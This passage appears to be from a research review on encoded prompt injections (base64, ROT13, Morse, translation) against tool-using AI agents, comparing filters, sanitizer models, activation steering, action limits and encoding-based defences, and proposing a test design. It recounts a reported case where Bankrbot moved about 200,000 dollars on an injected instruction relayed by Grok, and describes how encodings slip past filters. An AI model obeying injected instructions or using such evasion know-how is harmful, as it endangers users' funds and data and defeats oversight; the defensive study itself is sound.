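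Encrypted text should be harder for a model to read than base64, because decrypting it requires a key as well as knowledge of the format. The demonstration therefore makes it hard to argue that agents are safe from encoded injections just because models decode them poorly. SC Media reports that Adversa disclosed the problem in June and that Grok was still leaking data in August. But the article gives no success rate, so the attack might work nearly every time or only occasionally.

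### A reported theft using Morse code

In May 2026, an attacker reportedly used Morse code to take cryptocurrency from a digital wallet linked to Grok's account on X. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, a user reportedly asked Grok to translate a Morse code message and pass it on to Bankrbot, an AI agent that can transfer funds. Bankrbot then reportedly sent tokens worth about 200,000 dollars to the wallet named in the message.

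The prompt injection is better established than the use of Morse code. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes a statement from Bankr, the company behind Bankrbot, that a prompt injection got Grok to issue a transfer instruction. The quoted statement doesn't mention Morse code. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* attributes that detail partly to posts on X from around the time of the incident. The Insider, a Russian-language news outlet, repeats CryptoSlate's account, so it isn't independent confirmation.

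If the reports are accurate, Grok decoded the message and a separate system, Bankrbot, moved the money. A user asked Grok to translate some text, which is normally a harmless request, so Grok didn't have to recognise an unlabelled code or decode it unprompted. Bankrbot received Grok's public reply in plain text and didn't have to decode anything. The failure was that Bankrbot treated this reply as an authorised order. The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok* reports that Bankr had once blocked commands from Grok's replies for this reason but had left the block out of the latest version of its agent.

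Testing either system alone could have missed this problem. Grok would have passed as a chatbot that translates Morse code, and Bankrbot might have failed every decoding test and still made the transfer. But the incident doesn't show how much the Morse code contributed, because no one made a matching attempt in plain English.

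## What changes when a defence stands between the encoded text and the agent?

A defence may make encoded text a better choice for the attacker than plain English, depending on what the defence inspects. The language or encoding matters a great deal when the defence is a filter that reads the text, but a rule about which functions an agent may call applies regardless of how the text that led to the call was written.

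| Defence | What it inspects | Does the form of the injection matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword or pattern filter | The text as it arrives | Yes, a great deal |
| Decoder followed by a filter | The text after decoding | Only for translations and for encodings the decoder doesn't cover |
| Language model that rewrites tool results | The text, as far as that model can read it | Yes, sometimes in unexpected ways |
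| Edit to the agent's internal state | The numbers that represent what the agent has read | Yes, in a test on one small model |
| Limit on actions | The function call | Hardly, unless the call itself carries encoded data |

The evidence behind these rows comes from different studies with different attacks, and the last row rests mostly on reasoning.

### Filters that read the text as it arrives

Encoding hides forbidden phrases from a keyword filter, so a pattern filter looks for text that appears encoded, such as a long unbroken run of letters and digits that could be base64. It can detect such a run without decoding it, but it can't distinguish an encoded injection from an encoded attachment. It will also tend to miss ROT13, which keeps the spaces and word lengths of ordinary English.

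Trained classifiers are harder to predict. *SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences on coding agents based on six language models. The attacks were harmful requests from users rather than injections. In one condition, the researchers wrote the words most likely to trigger a refusal as ASCII art, with large letters made of keyboard characters.

ASCII art made little difference to either classifier in the comparison. With Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters), the agents refused 46.2 per cent of the plain requests and 47.1 per cent of those with ASCII art. With the much smaller Prompt Guard 2, the rates were 11.1 and 10.3 per cent, about the same as with no defence. But Prompt Guard 2 blocked nearly every request inside a well-known role-play jailbreak in plain English, because it recognised the template.

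These results probably don't extend to base64. ASCII art hid only a few words, so Llama Guard could still classify a request from the rest of its text, whereas encoding the whole request in base64 would leave no readable text.

### AttackEval's figure of 76 per cent

*AttackEval* (Wang, 2026) ranks obfuscation first among ten kinds of prompt injection, with an attack success rate of 0.76 against the strongest of three filters. Wang counts an attack as successful if the filter lets the text through, whether or not a model would then follow it, so the rate does not measure how often a model obeyed the injections. For the same reason, all ten kinds of attack score 1.00 when there is no filter.

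Wang wrote 25 prompts of each kind for a simulated assistant that was supposed to answer only questions about email. The simulation followed fixed rules and used no language model. The first filter looked for forbidden keywords. The second also looked for patterns, including base64-like strings and unusual characters, and the third added checks for manipulative language and for requests unrelated to email. The table converts some of the published rates into the number of prompts, out of 25, that passed.

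| Kind of attack | No filter | Keywords | Keywords and patterns | All checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | 25 | 21 | 18 | 19 |
| Splitting an instruction across messages | 25 | 16 | 13 | 13 |
| Emotional manipulation | 25 | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| Direct order to ignore instructions | 25 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Giving the model a new role | 25 | 17 | 7 | 3 |

The last two numbers in the top row don't fit Wang's description of the filters. If the third filter contains every check in the second, it should block every prompt the second blocks, yet it let through one more prompt than the second did. Wang says this is because the third filter relies on understanding what a text is for, which it can't do when the text is encoded. That would explain why the extra checks caught nothing new, but not how a prompt that the second filter blocked got through the third. Either the filters don't build on each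 other as described or the simulation is partly random.

The obfuscation category also mixes base64, hexadecimal and ROT13 with lookalike characters and leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. Wang doesn't report these separately. The second filter looked for base64-like strings, so the 18 prompts that passed it may be mostly of the other types. Obfuscation led the next kind of attack by only six prompts, so the order might have been different if another author had chosen the 25 prompts.

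The 0.76 is an estimate of only the first step in the four-step chain, reaching the model. Wang nevertheless concludes that even the most advanced models remain vulnerable to obfuscation, at the same rate. The experiment tested no such model, and the rates Wang gives for advanced models on obfuscation, direct orders and new roles are the same as the third filter's pass rates.

An even higher figure, 97.6 per cent, is for obfuscation combined with emotional manipulation. Wang calculated it from the separate pass rates, 0.76 and 0.44, using this formula:

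P(combined) = 0.76 + 0.44 − (0.76 × 0.44) + bonus

The first three terms come to about 0.866, so the bonus must be about 0.11. Wang set the bonus between 0.04 and 0.14, giving higher values to pairs of strategies that seemed to complement each other.

Without the bonus, the formula gives the chance that at least one of two independent attempts gets through. But a combined attack is a single message, and a filter blocks it if any check finds a problem. If the emotional part is in plain text and the two parts trigger the checks independently, both get through 0.76 × 0.44 = 33 per cent of the time. If the emotional part is encoded too, the filter can't detect it, and the chance of passing stays at 76 per cent. Both figures are well below 97.6 per cent.

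### What it costs to decode first

The obvious remedy for a filter that can't read encoded text is to decode the text first. Wang recommends this but warns that it takes a lot of computation and is prone to error. Decoding a single layer of base64 takes negligible computation, but the amount grows when the encoding or the number of layers is unknown.

The base64 form of "Hello" is SGVsbG8=, and encoding that again gives U0dWc2JHOD0=. A decoder that stops after one layer would pass the filter SGVsbG8=, which contains no forbidden word. If a filter has ten decoders and tries every sequence of up to three, each string has 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 possible decodings. Many of these fail immediately, since a hexadecimal decoder can reject any string that contains a letter after f. But some decoders, such as ROT13, accept almost any text, so the filter has to decode all of it and check whether the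 result looks like language.

Formats also overlap. Any four-letter English word, such as "meet", is valid base64, and "cafe" is also valid hexadecimal. Decoding either word gives bytes that aren't readable text, so the filter can usually discard the result. This check is harder to apply to short strings and binary files.

The number of layers of encoding a filter should remove depends on how many the agent can remove. A model without tools makes more mistakes with each layer, because errors in decoding the first corrupt the second. In the earlier invented example, a model decoded a string of 40 groups of four base64 characters perfectly about 67 per cent of the time. A second layer of base64 turns those 160 characters into 54 groups, and the chance of decoding both layers perfectly falls to about 39 per cent. An agent with a command line can remove both layers without error, so its filter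 has to remove more layers. Any filter needs a limit, since an attacker can always add another layer, and the operator has to decide what to do with text that is still encoded at that limit.

Blocking all encoded text would cause false alarms on attachments, access tokens and digital signatures. In an invented example, an agent reads 10,000 documents, of which 200 contain legitimate base64 and two contain a base64-encoded injection. Blocking all base64 stops both attacks but also blocks the 200 harmless documents. A filter that decodes the text first and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless content would block about two of those 200. It might miss an injection, but people could still use the agent for work that involves attachments.

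The filter also has to keep the decoded copy from reaching the agent, because the agent could then read the attacker's instructions without having to decode them.

### A language model as the filter

A language-model filter can decode some text itself, so the operator doesn't have to list every encoding in advance. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested one called the Sanitizer. It receives the user's task and the result of a tool call, rewrites the result without any suspected instructions, and passes the new version to the agent. In their tests, the agent and the Sanitizer usually ran on the same model.

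On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the Sanitizer reduced the success rate of the benchmark's stock attack from 57.7 per cent to zero. Benign utility also fell, from 83.0 to 74.1 per cent. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined the nine tasks that suffered most consistently and found that the Sanitizer had removed necessary information in only two. In the other seven, the agent had made its own mistakes. The Sanitizer also increased the time needed to run the whole benchmark without attacks from 511 to 1,697 seconds.

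Bhagwatkar and colleagues considered the stock attacks too weak and built a harder test with three stages, each used only if the one before it failed. The first stage used an existing AgentDojo attack. The second used seven templates that disguised the injection as trustworthy information, such as a status message. In the third, a language model used information about the defence to revise the attack up to ten times. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, the three stages combined got past the Sanitizer 30.0 per cent of the time and PromptArmor, a rival filter, 75.5 per cent of the time.

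None of the seven templates uses an encoding. The model in the third stage was free to try one, but the results don't show whether it did. The 30 per cent therefore mostly measures deceptive English, and doesn't show how well the Sanitizer would work against base64.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested encodings separately, including base64. They report that the Sanitizer caught most of those the system could process, but they give no counts. In one case, the Sanitizer detected an encoded injection and described it as potentially dangerous, but then decoded it into plain English and passed it to the agent, which carried it out.

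That failure shows why a filter's ability to decode isn't enough. The Sanitizer decoded the text, which is the second step of the chain, so the agent didn't have to. Bhagwatkar and colleagues suggest that the encoding was so rare online that GPT-4o's safety training hadn't covered it well. That would be mismatched generalization again, but in the filter instead of the agent. They don't report whether the agent would have decoded the text without the Sanitizer, so the defence may have made this attack work.

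A fairly simple precaution is to run the Sanitizer a second time, on its own output. This would probably have caught the decoded text, which was AgentDojo's stock attack, because the Sanitizer had reliably removed that attack when it arrived in plain English. The operator would pay for another model call on every tool result, and the second pass could remove more legitimate information.

### Changing the agent's instructions

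A developer can also try to make the agent itself more resistant. Wu and colleagues added security guidance to the agent's standing instructions, in documents of up to 10,000 characters that they call skills. A language model wrote each skill from examples of known attacks or from records of an agent's past failures. Broad skills covered every class of threat in the test, while narrow ones covered a single class that the operator had to know in advance.

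The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the agents carried out, averaged over the six models. The skills in the table are the ones based on past failures.

| Defence | Plain request | ASCII art |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 47.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 42.7 | 30.6 |
| Broad skill | 40.1 | 33.0 |
| Narrow skill | 10.1 | 13.8 |

ASCII art made undefended agents carry out fewer harmful requests, presumably because they sometimes misread the hidden words. The rate also fell with the broad skill, but by less than it did without a defence, so the skill was less effective against ASCII art than against plain text. Of the attacks that would have succeeded without a defence, 61 per cent still succeeded against the broad skill in plain text, and 70 per cent in ASCII art. The share nearly doubled for the narrow skill, from 15 to 29 per cent, and stayed at 65 per cent for Llama Guard.

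The narrow skills still gave by far the best protection. The role-play jailbreak, which was in plain English, was more effective against them than ASCII art and raised their rate to 31.2 per cent. Wu and colleagues suggest that reformulating a request weakens its match with the patterns in a skill, which can happen without any encoding.

The skills might do less against injections, which needn't look harmful. The study also doesn't show how much the skills interfere with normal work. The researchers counted refusals on 731 ordinary programming tasks, and the average refusal rate with skills based on known attacks was at most 0.14 per cent, but they didn't check whether the agents could still finish the tasks.

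### Editing the agent's internal state

*READABLE BEFORE ACTIONABLE* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of an encoded injection against a defence. The defence acts on the model while it is running. At each layer, a language model represents what it has read so far as a long list of numbers, called its internal state. The researchers compared the internal states when a command was an authorised instruction with those when it was only data in a tool result. The average difference is a direction, d, which points from "data" towards "instruction".

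The defence then edits the state, h, before the model chooses its next action:

new h = h − λ × max(0, (h · d) − μ) × d

Here h · d measures how far the state lies in the "instruction" direction, μ is its average for harmless text, and λ sets the strength of the edit. If the state lies below the average, the maximum is zero and nothing changes. If it lies one unit above, the defence moves it back by λ units. The main tests used λ = 32, which pushes such a state far below the average.

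Yu and colleagues tried this on Qwen-2.5-7B, placing attacks in six increasingly disguised forms in simulated tool results. They also fitted a second direction to obfuscated examples. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent for five of the six forms.

| Form of the attack | No defence | Original direction | Direction from obfuscated examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 85.1 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
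| Paraphrase | 82.4 | 14.2 | 10.5 |
| Leetspeak | 62.1 | 48.5 | 22.4 |
| Base64 | 45.2 | 39.1 | 25.1 |
| Semantic concealment | 74.2 | 62.1 | 34.2 |

The direct attack succeeded almost twice as often as base64 without the defence, but base64 succeeded more than four times as often as the direct attack once the defence was added. These measured results show the same reversal as the invented figures for a filter given earlier. A test on the undefended model would have ranked base64 as the least successful of these five forms, and a test of the defence on direct attacks alone would have made the defence look about 90 per cent effective.

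The defence is still useful, because the best attack in the table succeeds 62.1 per cent of the time with it and 85.1 per cent without it. Fitting the direction to obfuscated examples lowers that maximum to 34.2 per cent without weakening the defence against direct attacks. However, it isn't clear from the appendix with these results whether the examples included base64. If they did, the 25.1 per cent may not predict how well the defence would work against an encoding that wasn't in the examples.

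The original direction seems to fail because disguised attacks look more like harmless text when measured along it. On average, attacks and harmless text were 2.85 standard deviations apart for direct attacks, but only 0.99 for base64. If both groups followed a bell curve with the same spread, about 16 per cent of the base64 attacks would fall below the harmless average and escape the edit entirely, compared with 0.2 per cent of the direct ones. This overlap can't explain the whole failure, because most of the successful base64 attacks survived the edit. The direction probably also has less influence on how the model acts on encoded text. Yu and colleagues note that other features of the internal state might still reveal these attacks.

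Techniques other than encoding also weaken the defence. Semantic concealment, which, judging by its name, hides an instruction in the wording, had a higher success rate than base64 both with and without the edit. The defence seems to work best on attacks that resemble the examples used to build it, and base64 is one of several ways an attack can differ from them.

The base64 figures warrant caution. An undefended success rate of 45.2 per cent is surprisingly high for a model with 7 billion parameters, since *Base64Bench* found a slightly larger model almost useless at base64. The encoded strings may have been short, or the text around them may have told the model to decode them. The appendix doesn't describe the strings or the surrounding text, or give the number of attempts. In another set of simulated tool results, attacks in Pig Latin never succeeded even without a defence, so the form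 of an encoding clearly matters for this model too.

Simulated tool results are also easier to defend than full agent tasks. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, with no encoding, a direction learned from simulated data lowered the attack success rate only from 34.6 to 33.8 per cent, while one learned from the Slack tasks lowered it to 21.2 per cent. Yu and colleagues don't report a base64 test on AgentDojo. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, so a company that rents a model through an API normally can't use it.

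### Limits on what the agent can do

Suppose an agent may send email only to people in the user's address book. If an injection makes it try to email a stranger, the rule blocks the email whether the injection is in English, Zulu or base64, because the rule checks the recipient, not the injection. This defence acts on the fourth step of the chain, a completed action.

The rule has to come from outside the text the agent reads, and ordinary software has to enforce it. If a language model instead reads the encoded document to judge whether an action seems reasonable, the form of the text can again affect the result.

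CaMeL, a defence of this type proposed in 2025, runs an agent's actions through a restricted program interpreter with policies for each kind of task. Bhagwatkar and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce CaMeL's results on AgentDojo, so they quote the published ones, an attack success rate of 0 per cent and benign utility of 53.6 per cent. In their own runs, the undefended agent's benign utility was 83.0 per cent. Comparing figures from different runs is imprecise, but the loss of usefulness appears large. The attacks were in plain English, so these tests didn't measure whether CaMeL stops encoded attacks equally well, though its design implies that it would.

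Limits on actions also leave gaps. An injection can exploit actions the rules allow, such as deleting an email when the user's task involves tidying the inbox. It can also make the agent write a false summary, which needs no function call. Rules strict enough to prevent all harm would also block much of the work people want an agent to do.

Encoding can matter again when data leaves the system. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a second filter, the Minimizer, which removes unnecessary private data from a function call before the tool receives it. It cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 57.7 to 18.2 per cent. The Minimizer is a language model that never receives the injection, so the injection's form shouldn't affect it directly. But if an agent encoded a passport number in base64 before sending it, the Minimizer would have to recognise the encoded number. This is plausible, because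 Sahu and colleagues found that chatbots sometimes leaked protected instructions in encoded replies. A rule limiting who may receive the data would work whatever form the data was in.

The Minimizer also lowered benign utility, from 83.0 to 70.0 per cent. In one harmless task, the agent requested prices for a list of hotels, and the Minimizer replaced the list with famous hotels that weren't on it. A fixed rule could have blocked the call, but it wouldn't have substituted other hotels.

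### Encoding as a defence

Developers can also use encoding as a defence. Hines and colleagues (2024) proposed a family of methods called spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can tell it from the user's instructions. One version encodes the outside text in base64 and leaves the user's request in ordinary English. The developer hopes that the model will read the encoded text without following any instructions in it.

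Results for spotlighting depend on the version. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested one that puts special characters around tool results, and it lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo only from 57.7 to 41.7 per cent. We can't infer from this how well the base64 version works.

*Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings* (Zhang, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) did test base64, using 2024 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o without tools. The injections were in emails, tables, news articles and questions about code. The table shows the attack success rate in per cent for three of these.

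| Model and defence | Emails | Tables | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, none | 14.3 | 34.5 | 25.4 |
| GPT-4, base64 | 3.4 | 10.4 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4, mixture | 1.2 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o, none | 12.0 | 36.8 | 26.0 |
| GPT-4o, base64 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o, mixture | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Base64 made the attacks much less successful, but it also made the models worse at their tasks. The next table gives scores on four tests: academic questions (MMLU), mathematics in several languages (MGSM), translation (WMT) and general questions (WebQ).

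| Model and defence | MMLU | MGSM | WMT | WebQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, none | 83.0 | 38.6 | 49.2 | 34.4 |
| GPT-4, base64 | 44.6 | 19.1 | 39.9 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4, mixture | 77.2 | 36.8 | 42.5 | 46.2 |
| GPT-4o, none | 79.9 | 53.1 | 49.6 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4o, base64 | 64.9 | 5.2 | 14.1 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o, mixture | 75.5 | 52.0 | 44.9 | 25.3 |

A drop in mathematics score from 53.1 to 5.2 leaves an assistant of little use for mathematics, even if it is safe. The mixture of encodings recovers most of the loss. The model answers three times, reading the outside text once as it is, once in base64 and once in a Caesar cipher. If the task is to choose a label, the system adds up each label's probabilities from the three answers and picks the label with the highest total. For other tasks, the model reads its three answers and writes a final one.

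In an invented example, a negative review contains an instruction to call it positive. The model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 for the plain text, 0.2 for the base64 version and 0.3 for the Caesar version. The probabilities add up to 1.4 for "positive" and 1.6 for "negative", so the correct label wins even though the injection fooled the model on the plain text.

The method is harder to apply to an agent. One of the three readings is of the plain text, and if that reading leads to a function call, the call may do harm before the system compares the answers. A developer would have to hold back every call until all three readings were complete, then decide what to do if they disagreed. Zhang and colleagues didn't test tools, so their figures don't cover this. The three readings and the final answer also take more computation than a single reading, though the three readings can run at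 the same time.

It's also unclear why base64 makes attacks fail. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the clear boundary between ordinary text and encoded text. But the models may have been unable to read the injection properly, just as they couldn't read the mathematics. With base64, GPT-4o scored lower than GPT-4 on seven of the nine tasks in the full comparison and was less vulnerable to attack on all four kinds of document. That pattern fits the second explanation, although two models are too few to settle the question. Newer models read base64 far better, so they should lose less accuracy. They should also stay safe if the boundary protects them, but the protection will fade if it comes from misreading.

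### When the injection is already encoded

If an injection is already in base64, encoding the whole document adds a second layer. The model has to decode the outer layer to read the document, and would then find the attacker's base64 string in the middle of ordinary text. A model without tools should make more mistakes with two layers than one, so the defence should make this attack harder. But the developer's instructions have told the model to decode base64, so it may decode the attacker's string too. Zhang and colleagues average their results across 50 types of attack and give no separate figure for injections that were already encoded.

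The Caesar cipher has a more basic problem, because two shifts can cancel out. If the defence shifts letters by 13 places, an injection in ROT13 returns to plain English. "Uryyb" becomes "Hello", while the rest of the document is scrambled. The injection would then be the only readable text, and it would look like part of the user's request. A developer can reduce this risk by choosing the shift at random for each document. Base64 doesn't have this problem, because encoding a text again only makes it longer.

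A defence can also separate outside text from the user's request by rendering that text as an image, if the model can read images. The image keeps the original characters and adds no second layer of encoding, so an injection in Bangla or base64 stays in that form. To decode a base64 string, the model must first recognise every character, and a misread letter does more damage there than in an English sentence. The defence should therefore disrupt encoded injections more than plain ones, but the same reading errors would also affect any legitimate code, account number or web address in the document.

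## Why are there so few tests, and what would a good one measure?

A good test would give encoded injections to a tool-using agent, keep a defence running, report results for each encoding separately and check that the model could read the encoded text. No study found so far does all four, but several do two or three, and two studies from 2026 come closer.

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, gave an agent a made-up secret and asked it to summarise a web page that contained an injected instruction to send the secret to an outside server. One of their ten kinds of injection used base64, and it failed in all 20 trials on each of three models. On GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, a direct instruction in plain English never worked either, so those results can't show whether base64 made the injection less effective. Plain English worked 70 per cent of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, but a model of that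 size may be unable to read base64. With only 20 trials per model, success rates of up to about 14 per cent also can't be ruled out.

Most of Rahman and Kim's work on encodings concerned data leaving the system. They tested a guard that decodes outgoing text and then looks for the secret. The guard didn't cover ROT13, and secrets in ROT13 got past it every time. They also checked which encodings the model could write, and it wrote five out of six reliably. But writing ROT13 on request is a different skill from noticing and reading it on a web page.

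*Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tests a defence on models that accept images as well as text. The defence decodes a harmful request before filtering it. The paper checks whether the target model can decode the request by measuring whether it can restate the original from the encoded version. But the attacker is the user, and the paper does not test agents.

| Study | Agent | Defence in the loop | Separate results | Decoding check reported |
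|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | No | No | Base64, ROT13 | No |
| Gu and Liu | No | No | Hexadecimal | No |
| Sahu and colleagues | No | Yes | 13 formats, in replies only | Yes, for writing |
| *Blind, Not Weak* | No | Yes | Base64 is one of 11 attacks | Yes |
| Wang (*AttackEval*) | No model at all | Filters alone | No, pooled | No |
| Muhtadi and Tazwar | No tool calls | Yes | Bangla | No |
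| Shi and colleagues | Yes | Not in the translation test | Four languages | No |
| Rall and colleagues | Yes | No | Base64, binary, Hindi | No |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Yes | No, filters off | No, pooled | No |
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No rates | No |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Injections stayed in English | No |
| Rahman and Kim | Yes, one step | Yes, mostly on plain-English attacks | Base64 | Yes, for writing |
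| Yu and colleagues | Simulated tool results | Yes | Base64, leetspeak | No |

Yu and colleagues come closest, having tested encoded injections against a defence. But their main results cover only one model, with 7 billion parameters, and don't show that it could read the base64. There is still no test of current agents that measures each encoding separately and checks whether the model can decode it. The largest gaps are hexadecimal and ROT13, since none of the results described so far gives a success rate for either against an agent.

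### What the benchmarks contain

One well-documented explanation is that agent benchmarks come with attacks in plain language, so researchers who want encoded versions have to add them. AgentDojo's widely used "important instructions" attack is a message that claims to come from the user and asks the agent to do something else first. InjecAgent, an older benchmark with pre-written tool results, uses either a bare request or the same request after an order to ignore previous instructions.

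*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the newest large benchmark, gave 19 models 40 programming and administration tasks and planted attacks in places such as files and terminal output. The agents worked through a command line, so they could have decoded any base64 they found. But all 56 attacks are hand-written in English, and the only obfuscation is a string of odd characters added to the end. GCG, an automated search that uses a model's gradients, finds those characters, and the instruction before them stays readable. The paper lists the restriction to English among its limitations.

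In *SoK*, a wider survey, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) merged 20 public datasets into a collection of 444,498 attack instructions and sorted thousands of them by how they work. One of their six classes covers changes that affect how easily an inspector can read an instruction. They conclude that widely used agent benchmarks test only part of the range of attacks, and that attackers in one competition favoured methods the benchmarks undersample. These findings support the general point but are not specific to base64.

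The gap persists because most researchers start from an existing set of attacks, and the benchmarks they draw on leave out encodings. The possible reasons for this omission are mostly inferences.

### Why designers might have left encodings out

Plain attacks already succeed on undefended agents, so a researcher who wants to show that agents are vulnerable doesn't need to disguise them. Bhagwatkar and colleagues measured a 69.3 per cent success rate for InjecAgent's basic attacks on Llama 3.3 70B, and the average in INFUSE was 19.6 per cent. This may be why designers skipped encodings, but that is an inference. The explanation also becomes weaker as models improve. On GPT-4o, InjecAgent's basic attacks succeeded only 8.3 per cent of the time.

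Encodings also look like poor attacks when there is no filter to evade. In the web-search test, success fell as the changes to the text became heavier. *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (2026) reports that, on chatbots, encodings that followed fixed rules succeeded 9 to 11 per cent of the time, against 7 to 10 per cent for unencoded requests. Requests that another language model had recast as mathematical problems succeeded 46 to 56 per cent of the time. Test designers who chose attacks by their results on undefended models would drop the fixed-rule encodings. No source reports that designers chose this way, but if they did, they discarded attacks whose main advantage is getting past a filter.

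Researchers prefer attacks optimised against a given defence, as their recommendations and tools show. Bhagwatkar and colleagues urge benchmark designers to include attacks that adapt to the defence. *AutoDojo* (2026) uses a language model to work out why earlier injections failed and propose better ones. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, adapted GCG and TAP to AgentDojo, and TAP succeeded about 5 per cent of the time even on GPT-5. The preference is sensible, because a defence that stops a fixed list of attacks may fail against an attacker who studies the defence.

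It may draw effort away from encodings, though this is again an inference. An automated search could in principle discover base64. But in the version of TAP that Hofer and colleagues used, a judge scores each attempt from 1 to 10 by how willing the agent seems to follow it, and the search builds on the attempts that score well. A base64 string that the agent ignores would score as badly as a hopeless English one, even if a small change would have made it work, so the search might give up on encodings early. A fixed encoded attack is still worth testing, because anyone can produce one without access to the defence.

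Some tests may have been run but not published. Bhagwatkar and colleagues gave no counts for the encodings they tried against their Sanitizer, and described only Braille, the one that got through. Counts for the others could have filled part of the table. This is one documented case, and it is not known how often other researchers have left out attacks that failed.

Cost is the weakest explanation. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues recorded fees of about 135 dollars for a version of INFUSE with 38,637 attack runs. That total is low partly because they ran much of the test on open models on their own hardware, and it excludes GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. Still, *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) compares seven defences, with 1,433 attacked runs for each pairing of a model with a defence, so researchers can evidently afford large tests. The added cost of including base64 would mostly be the fees for extra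 runs, since the encoding takes one line of code.

### A design that isolates the encoding

The main question is whether an attacker facing a defence does better by encoding or translating an instruction than by leaving it in plain English. To answer it, researchers have to change the form of the injection while keeping its content, its position and the user's task the same.

| What varies | Values |
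|---|---|
| Form of the injection | Plain English, base64, hexadecimal, ROT13, one translation |
| Defence | None, a trained filter, the same filter after a decoder, a rule on actions |
| Model | Three that differ in how well they decode |

Testing the same filter with and without a decoder shows what the decoder adds. A rule that limits the agent's actions, such as a list of permitted recipients, should stop an injection equally well whatever language or obfuscation it uses, so an attack that gets past it would reveal a flaw in the rule.

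A good test would use many different wordings for its injections. When Rahman and Kim rewrote one effective attack five ways, the success rates on GPT-4o ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Researchers shouldn't choose the wordings that work best in plain English and then encode or translate them, because that selection would favour plain English, as it may have in Google DeepMind's translation test. A native speaker should translate the injections into a language that the models read well. If every document stays in English, the result applies only to foreign-language instructions in English documents.

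Whether the agents have a command line can affect a test's results. If an agent runs a decoder, the decoded instruction comes back as a tool result, so a filter that inspects every tool result can catch it in plain English even if it missed the encoded version. If the model decodes the string itself, there is no decoded tool result for the filter to inspect. A command line makes decoding more reliable, but it can also expose the attack. The simplest choice is to give every agent a command line and record whether the agent uses it.

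### Checking that the model can read the text

A decoding check should use harmless strings of the same length as the injections. Asking the model to decode a string measures its ability under the easiest conditions. A harder check could adapt a method from AgentDojo, which, as Hofer and colleagues describe, gives the agent each attacker's goal as an ordinary user request to find out whether it can complete the task. Researchers could do the same with the request in base64. If the agent carries out the encoded request for a user but not when the same text is in an email, the difference isn't due to an inability to decode it.

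Neither check shows whether the agent decodes text without being asked. To test this, researchers could put a harmless encoded fact, such as the new date of a meeting, in a document and ask the agent for a summary. If the date appears in the summary, the agent decoded it without being asked.

The design also needs legitimate tasks that involve encoded data or other languages. An agent might have to forward an email with a base64 attachment, compare two hexadecimal checksums, or answer a customer who writes in the language of the translated injections. These tasks would show whether a defence blocks only attacks or anything unfamiliar. With 90 such runs for each combination of model and defence, matching the number of attack-free runs in *Beyond Instruction Override*, researchers could estimate a completion rate of 80 per cent to within about 8 points. This would add 1,080 runs to the grid.

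These tasks need careful scoring. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that some AgentDojo injections overwrote information the agent needed, and that some checks failed an agent for sending an extra message even though it had done what the user asked. After they fixed such problems, the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed under attack rose from 60.9 to 72.2 per cent, with no change to the agent.

### Recording where each attempt fails

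A low success rate means little unless the log shows which of the four steps failed.

| Step | What to record |
|---|---|
| Reaching the model | The filter's verdict and the exact text that the model received |
| Decoding | Decoded words in the model's reasoning, its reply or its commands |
| Taken as an instruction | A stated plan or a function call towards the attacker's goal |
| Completed action | The contents of the simulated mailbox, account or files afterwards |

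The decoding step is the hardest to observe. A model can read base64 without writing out the decoded words, and some companies don't show their models' full reasoning. A good test would count runs with no trace of decoding separately, because counting them as failures to decode would repeat the web-search study's mistake of guessing at the cause.

Researchers should judge the last step by checking the state of the simulated environment, as AgentDojo does, rather than by using another model as the judge. When Nguyen, Guo and colleagues compared their automated judge with human readers, the judge missed 24 of the 60 runs in which people thought the agent had complied. For the middle steps, people could label a random sample of the logs.

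A run can also end because the agent runs out of budget. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate in INFUSE, 3.2 per cent, but a spending cap cut its runs short, and the paper warns against treating the figure as evidence of robustness. Decoding a long string uses tokens and turns, so a tight cap could make encoded injections look weaker than they are.

### How many runs it takes

Suppose that, behind a filter, injections in plain English succeed 2 per cent of the time and those in base64 succeed 5 per cent of the time. Differences of about this size occur in practice. *pikit* (2026) reports that defences lowered the success rate from 6.00 to 1.69 per cent across 2,817 matched pairs of runs on a coding agent.

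Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, called 80 per cent power, and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of runs needed for each condition, n, is then:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.035 × 0.965) + 0.84 × √(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.98)]² ÷ (0.05 − 0.02)²

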